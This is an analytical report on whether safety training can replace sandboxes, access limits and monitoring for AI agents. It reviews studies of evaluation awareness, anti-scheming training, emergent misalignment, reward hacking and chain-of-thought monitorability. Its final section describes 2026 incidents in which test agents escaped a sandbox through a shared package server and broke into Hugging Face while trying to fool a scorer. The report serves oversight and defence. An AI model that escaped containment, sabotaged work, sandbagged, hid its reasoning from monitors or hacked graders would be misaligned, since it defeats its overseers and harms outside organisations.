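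A rough calculation suggests that models' written suspicions of being tested can explain only part of the difference in their misuse rates. If Sonnet 5.5's misuse rate was 1.6%, the top of the range, and all of its misuse happened in the 33% of scenarios where it didn't mention a test, its rate in those scenarios would be about 4.8%. That is still less than a fifth of Mythos 5's rate.

Models may also register that they are in a test without writing it down, so Anthropic looks for signs in their internal activity too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, a judge model found that an internal sense of being in a test was connected to a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly objects that the card contains almost no estimate of whether this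 made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a high awareness score can accompany a large error in either direction or almost none.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who tested only in obvious test environments would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

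Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with results from similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, against 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

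The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was measuring. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because a model on guard against planted instructions will treat a genuine warning as one. The researchers caution that they matched the tests to real cases only approximately. O'Rahilly has also said that, in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes followed restrictions better when it treated the situation as real. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

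More realistic tests would help. When UK AISI replayed real deployment tasks through a new testing tool, models couldn't reliably distinguish the replays from the original data. But the scenarios it had generated to test safety were still somewhat recognisable as tests, and these matter most here because real records contain few dangerous opportunities to replay. OpenAI adds that even a replay can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, and that each generation of models is better at noticing. A developer comparing this year's training with last year's may therefore need a new test, which makes the comparison harder.

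### Training against scheming

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The paper compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, before and after training against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Because it compares each model before and after training, it gives better evidence about the effects of training than Siren's comparison of different models.

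The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a set of written principles before it acts. In this case, the principles prohibited deceiving people or acting covertly, and required the model to raise conflicts openly with a person. The researchers measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction for each.

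The thirtyfold reduction is a large effect on situations the training hadn't covered, but some serious failures remained. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers changed how much the models' reasoning referred to testing. The models took fewer covert actions when they treated the situation as a test in their reasoning, and more when they didn't. Some of the reduction may therefore disappear in real use, though the experiment can't show how much.

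Reducing one failure can also leave others in place. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, in which models threatened people to pursue their own goals. Its later case studies cover different behaviour, including altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on the model's behalf.

### Automated repair

Researchers can only train against failures they know about, and finding a remedy for each one takes time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find these remedies. They chose ten failures, including deception, prompt injection and giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training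 method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each safety benchmark:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

If a model resisted 40% of attacks before training and 85% afterwards, the fraction of the gap to full resistance that training closed would be 0.45/0.60, or 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a method that did very well on two benchmarks but made no improvement on a third would score zero.

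For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Training against a single test is therefore a poor way to make a model safer in general, even if the model scores very well on that test.

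Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so developers may soon be able to repair known failures much faster and more cheaply.

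Easier repair would strengthen the case for relying on training, but only for failures that someone can measure. Most of the models in the study were small, with two to seven billion weights, and in the example above, 15% of attacks still succeed at a closed fraction of 75%. The agents also needed supervision, since monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. The cheating included building training data that imitated the benchmark and concealing a step that broke the rules.

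*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without such clear scores is more dangerous. Much of it depends on judgements that people find hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks. A company deciding whether it could do without a sandbox would face the problem, because it would need to know about failures that nobody has yet described.

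### GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber tests

A newer model can be safer in one setting and more dangerous in another. When OpenAI re-ran internal coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September 2026, UK AISI reported that in a different kind of test, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol (covered by The Next Web in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

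UK AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation, so no real organisation was harmed. It used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block some requests and actions, turned off. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate the rate for the public product or for ordinary coding work.

Removing the classifiers makes the result useful for judging training, since it shows more of what the model does on its own. But a run counts only if the model both starts the attack and completes it, so the rate reflects both inclination and capability. If both models had started an attack in 35% of runs, and Sol had finished 18% of those while Astra finished 83%, the results would be about 6.3% and 29%. Astra would then be more capable than Sol but no more inclined to attack. Separate figures for starting and finishing would show whether training had become less effective.

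The company with the coding agent has reason to worry whether the fourfold rise in successful attacks comes from more attempts or greater skill, because the damage is the same. The company wouldn't have learned of the rise from OpenAI's lower rate of flags on coding tasks, because few coding tasks present an opportunity for such an attack.

### How later fine-tuning weakens safety training

A model that passes every test may lose the tested behaviour in later training. If a company fine-tunes it only on code, the loss doesn't reward it for still refusing dangerous requests or asking before it deletes records. The same weights affect both coding and refusal, so a change that improves coding can disrupt refusal.

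Safety training may be easy to disturb because its effects are shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that it mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. A refusal usually begins with a recognisable phrase, and once the model has produced it, the rest of the refusal follows. Later training that makes those opening words less likely can remove much of the protection. They also found that safety training lasted better when it affected more of the answer, so developers can reduce this weakness.

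Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour on unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the misalignment, and the model had apparently learned something general from the deception in the examples.

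In another version of the experiment, the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A company that tested the model without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

Misalignment can also emerge without deliberately bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that was given information about ways to cheat and then learned to cheat the graders in real coding environments. The model also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. This is a serious problem for replacing controls with training, because the misbehaviour remained in the setting where an agent can do the most damage.

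These effects are often reversible. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in an affected model. Anthropic prevented 75–90% of the later misalignment by telling its model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment. But a company has to notice the problem before it can reverse it, and one that fine-tunes a coding agent on its own code may only test whether the agent's code has improved.

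### Models with public weights

Public weights make this problem worse, because anyone can fine-tune a copy and the developer can't correct or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Safety results for the released version may therefore not apply to the copy someone is running.

Before releasing a model, a developer can test a modified version of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. The modified model generally did worse than o3, which was part of OpenAI's case for release. Because that case is based on the modified model's limited capabilities, it doesn't depend on gpt-oss continuing to refuse harmful requests after others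 modify it.

Training can also produce an inability that is harder to reverse than a refusal. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, so that their models learned little about the subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining, and their other abilities didn't noticeably decline. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. An access limit on the search tool would prevent the latter, but anyone running a downloaded copy can decide whether to apply one.

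Filtering would do little for the coding agent, since its job requires it to know how to delete records. If the agent's company fine-tunes public weights, it can't rely on the original developer's safety results, and it probably lacks the means to repeat all the tests. A read-only database account protects the records equally well before and after fine-tuning.

### Testing substitution directly

Most of these experiments vary the training but not the controls. To test whether one can replace the other, researchers would have to vary both on the same tasks and compare a well-trained model without a control to a less well-trained model with that control.

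Siren comes close to doing this. Mythos 5 had the highest misuse rate, which fell to 0.1% with all three added measures. The recent models had rates of 0.6–1.6% without any of the measures. On these scenarios, the added measures therefore prevented more misuse than several months of model development had. The comparison is biased towards the measures, because Anthropic had tuned the command check on the same scenarios. It also doesn't fully separate the effects of controls and training, because the written rules and the reporting tool work only if the model responds to them, and only the command check can block an action.

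Siren also did not test the simplest control, a sandbox without the flaws. These were known errors that an administrator could have fixed, and fixing them would have blocked those routes for all six models. Training is most valuable against flaws that nobody has found yet, because they can't be patched in advance. This justifies training the model in case the sandbox fails, but it doesn't justify removing the sandbox.

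A laboratory test can give a company good reason to choose one model over another for a particular kind of work, or to add a rule to the system prompt. Removing a boundary such as a sandbox would take much stronger evidence. The company would need to know how often the model attempts something harmful in the company's own use, including in ways no test has covered, and that rate would have to hold after the next update. The company could get closer to this evidence by running the new model on real work behind the existing sandbox for several months and counting how often the sandbox blocks something, but it would have to keep the sandbox in place to collect that data.

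## How well sandboxes, access limits and monitoring work in use

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three products: claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, a coding agent; and Claude Cowork, which does office work on a user's own computer. It covers about two years of real use and includes several controls that failed. But Anthropic sells all three products, supplied the figures itself and chose which failures to describe, so outsiders can't check most of the account.

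### Three kinds of sandbox

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts only for the session. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where the operating system stops it from changing files outside the project folder and blocks network connections by default. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can access only the folders the user has shared.

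| Product | Sandbox | What a failure could damage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container on Anthropic's servers | Little beyond the session's own files | No lasting workspace, no access to the user's files |
| Claude Code | Operating-system limits | The project folder | The user has to judge requests to go beyond the limits |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | The shared folders | Slower start, and security software can't see inside |

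Anthropic based its choice of isolation partly on who would use the product. A developer can usually read a command and tell whether it is dangerous, but an office worker usually can't, so Cowork has a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. A container like claude.ai's would suit the coding agent while it writes a clean-up script and tests it on invented records, but would be no use for running that script on the production database.

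Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and networks. An agent that can reach the internet can send out any secret it can read. Limiting only the network may not prevent this, because an agent that can change any file may be able to undo the limit.

In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for commands within the sandbox's limits. This figure measures convenience. Fewer prompts would also improve safety if developers read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether they do.

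The virtual machine is the stronger barrier, but Anthropic had to weaken its original design slightly. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and left inside only the code the agent runs, which it says made little difference to security. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it, so a planted instruction or a careless click can lead to a command running without the sandbox.

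Most of the failures Anthropic describes were in parts it had built itself. Three flaws that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 allowed code in a downloaded project to run before the user had said whether to trust it. Another failure involved Anthropic's own program for filtering Cowork's network traffic. The standard components, which attackers had tested for years before AI agents existed, held up.

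These are only a handful of failures, and Anthropic was more likely to find faults in the newer parts because it had concentrated its own security review there. Still, a company that writes its own sandbox should expect it to fail more often than a widely used one. Such flaws matter even without an attacker, since recent Claude models went through planted openings in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios.

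### Credentials and approved destinations

An agent can't leak credentials it never receives. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, the credentials for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox. The agent has only a limited pass, which it sends with its request to a separate program called a proxy. The proxy checks the pass and the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, then adds the real credential and forwards the request.

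The company with the coding agent could protect its database password in the same way. A planted instruction might then make the agent search every file it can open, but it would not find the password. The agent could still misuse whatever the proxy lets through. If the proxy forwards deletions, the agent can still delete customers' records, so the company also needs to limit which requests the proxy forwards.

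In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a deceived employee's prompt led Claude Code to send out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same. Either keeping the agent out of the folder with the credentials or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak.

Blocking an agent's connections is hard because it usually needs some of them. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher then showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to those servers, into an account the attacker controlled. The sandbox let the upload through because its filter checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential, and now advises developers to assume that approving a site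 permits everything anyone can do through it.

The coding agent might face the same problem with a code-sharing site. It needs to send its work to the company's private repository, but the site also hosts public repositories, where anyone could see a copy of the customer table. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, the automatic checker that can replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts, blocked the attempt. If the site lets the company approve a single repository, an access limit would block such uploads more reliably. Otherwise, a checker has to tell a routine upload from a leak.

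### Limits on who may use a model

The strictest limit on who may use a model is to withhold it from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Withholding a model prevents public misuse while it lasts, but it also denies the public the model's benefits. Anthropic treats the restriction as a way to gain time, and expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have improved.

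OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on some of what it can do. Astra is the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. A control outside the model identifies these users, but the refusal depends on training.

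These limits reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but they can't guarantee that the remaining users are safe. Criminals can steal an approved user's account or trick the user, as in Anthropic's exercise. The limits also don't restrict a developer's own staff and agents, who use the model before anyone else. For Astra, OpenAI added stricter isolation and full monitoring of internal use, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation first. The harm prevented by restricted release is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks a wider release would have led to.

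### Asking people to approve each action

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if 99 out of 100 commands are safe, a fully attentive user will approve 99% of them.

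In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would do no harm if approved. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

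Anthropic published this result while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also were not risking their own data, and an engineer would probably be more careful with a production database. But the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention weakens with repetition, as Anthropic had already concluded from ordinary use.

The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

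People can do better when they understand what they are approving. In the independent study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They read plain descriptions such as "read private messages" instead of computer commands, and the session was short. The actions were also milder than those in Anthropic's experiment, and most people allowed the least troubling one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

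A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach and three legitimate actions, so the number of prompts fell from 18 to ten. But the people in this group made the final decision, and they blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so they blocked only about 40% of overreach overall. Yan assigned some late participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but people rarely chose them. A company may therefore get more protection if an administrator sets firm limits than if each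 user decides.

### Automatic checks and false alarms

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode caught 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones, though they caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures for ordinary work.

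In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A stricter checker would catch more of these cases but also block more commands that users want.

Blocking a safe command is a false alarm. Since nearly all commands are safe, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose the coding agent's 10,000 tasks a year send 500,000 commands to the checker, and 100 of them are harmful. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking. A second stage, which reasons at more length, then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. At Anthropic's measured rates, the company would see roughly these results:

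| Check | Harmful commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 93 | 42,500 |
| Both stages | 83 | 2,000 |

The second stage would remove about 40,000 false alarms but let ten additional harmful commands through. Even then, 96% of the blocked commands would be safe, and an engineer who had to review each one would soon expect every alarm to be false. Anthropic reduces this burden by sending the refusal back to Claude, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

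Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions the safety system didn't flag.

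Judging one command at a time can miss harm that develops over a long session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews whole sessions and making other changes. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, which another company might consider more serious, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines.

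### Activity that isolation hides

A strong sandbox can make monitoring harder. Many companies install security software that watches the programs on each employee's computer for suspicious behaviour. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what Claude is doing inside it. Administrators can retrieve Claude's activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

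The company with the coding agent could put a monitor inside the sandbox or at its edge. A monitor inside can record more of what the agent does, but an agent that gains control of the sandbox might tamper with it. A monitor at the edge is harder for the agent to reach, but it covers only what crosses the boundary, so it would detect customer data going out but not the agent ruining its own project folder.

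### Reading a model's reasoning

Some monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. Unlike a read-only account, this control depends on how the developer built and trained the model.

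OpenAI's earlier results were encouraging because reinforcement learning, at the scale the company was then using, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI welcomed the models' trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, because it makes hiding anything from a monitor hard.

Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it controls its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI has seen no sign that it hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the system card reporting that monitorability also fell on OpenAI's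 standard evaluations, which don't encourage evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, so Astra may attempt harm less often but be harder to catch when it does. These two changes could cancel out. The same could happen with a model that attempts harm less often but gets through boundaries more easily.

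Training can cause this problem directly. If a grader reads a model's reasoning and lowers the score whenever it mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it while continuing to cheat. OpenAI therefore aims to keep the reasoning hidden from the automated graders it uses in reinforcement learning, but it disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

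A model's design may also affect how well its reasoning can be monitored. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly and may let it do more work before it writes anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. According to TNW (2026), Pachocki had written that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", which he blamed on confused reporting. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had already called monitoring of a model's written reasoning fragile.

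Auto mode avoids the problem by ignoring the reasoning. Its command checker receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. It should therefore work equally well if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable. But it can miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking commands, which a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitor as complementary.

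### What the controls cost

Monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI monitors every public session in which Astra uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20%. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

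Sandboxes take more work to maintain because someone has to configure each new tool. They also block tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer. Manual approval takes time and attention, and many users turn it off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Hospital staff who found patient lifts inconvenient similarly went back to lifting patients by hand. A checker that misses 17% of harmful actions can therefore prevent more harm than a stricter control that people turn off.

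Auto mode recovers much of the lost time. Anthropic reports that Teams and Enterprise customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, although people who adopt it may already have been more productive. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

A tight boundary can also reduce the need for supervision. Anthropic offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without anyone approving individual actions. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer says he grew tired of Claude Code's requests for approval and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He considered it relatively safe to approve file edits automatically because the agent could reach only its working folder. He suggests giving each task a separate copy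 of the agent, with access to only what that task needs, and reviewing the finished work.

The coding agent could work this way for much of its job. It would write the clean-up script in a sandbox, using invented records, and an engineer would read one finished script instead of approving 200 commands. People seem to look harder at larger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though they may reject many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety. This works less well when the agent has to act on live data as it goes, such as when it repairs a database during an outage.

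A reader of the Understanding AI article objected that a sandbox works only until the agent is capable enough to break out, and that human approval works only until the agent can talk people into agreeing. Both are good reasons to keep some monitoring even behind a strong boundary. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Because the attention of Anthropic's testers declined quickly, a company that follows this advice should limit the number of reviews so that its engineers can read each change carefully.

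## What failed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have disclosed other cases in which agents acted on real websites and systems without permission. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports on it in August.

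### The test OpenAI was running

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack, then prove that the attack works by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI had trained the internal model, which caused most of the damage, to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

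OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that stop its products from doing dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts and without Auto-review. The main remaining safeguard was isolation, since each agent worked in a separate container without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran itself.

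Many agents used the same credential for the package server, which could fetch files from the internet for them. Restrictions on internet access, software and contact between agents therefore all depended on this server. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's outer network controls blocked its first attempt to go online, but it then got online through the package server. Flaws in one shared service had defeated safeguards that looked separate, which is called a common-cause failure.

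### Eight weeks of warnings

Agents had been getting online through the server since May, so OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | A team noticed, but the access continued |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the server | Traced an alert to the test on 27 June and let the run continue |
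| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it by 6 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing until 19 July |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours after an alert |

On 27 June, a tool raised an alert after detecting scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, which may have made the activity look normal. Alderson calls the alert the control that mattered most that day and points out that it worked perfectly, so the failure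 was in the decision that followed.

Stopping that run would probably not have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were online again within a day. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests off until it understood why agents kept looking for a way out. Its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

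Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by the blogger Philipp Dubach, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions across the whole campaign. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after they set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's systems too.

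The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private benchmark data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports no sign that the agents altered public models or datasets. It also reports that some providers' guardrails could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers, so the investigators analysed the logs with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware.

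OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its research systems. The company had to rebuild a whole cluster of machines. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* adds that OpenAI delayed research and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

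Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit was not exploitable. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had a universal method of cheating within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

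OpenAI's figures suggest that seemingly impossible tasks also contributed to the cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have counted as elimination in the industrial hierarchy, since it would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. It would also have had a drawback, because some of the 198 may be solvable and OpenAI wanted to know what its best models could do.

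The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits METR's account. The agents apparently did not want to damage Hugging Face, but their training did not stop them from breaking into it when that seemed useful.

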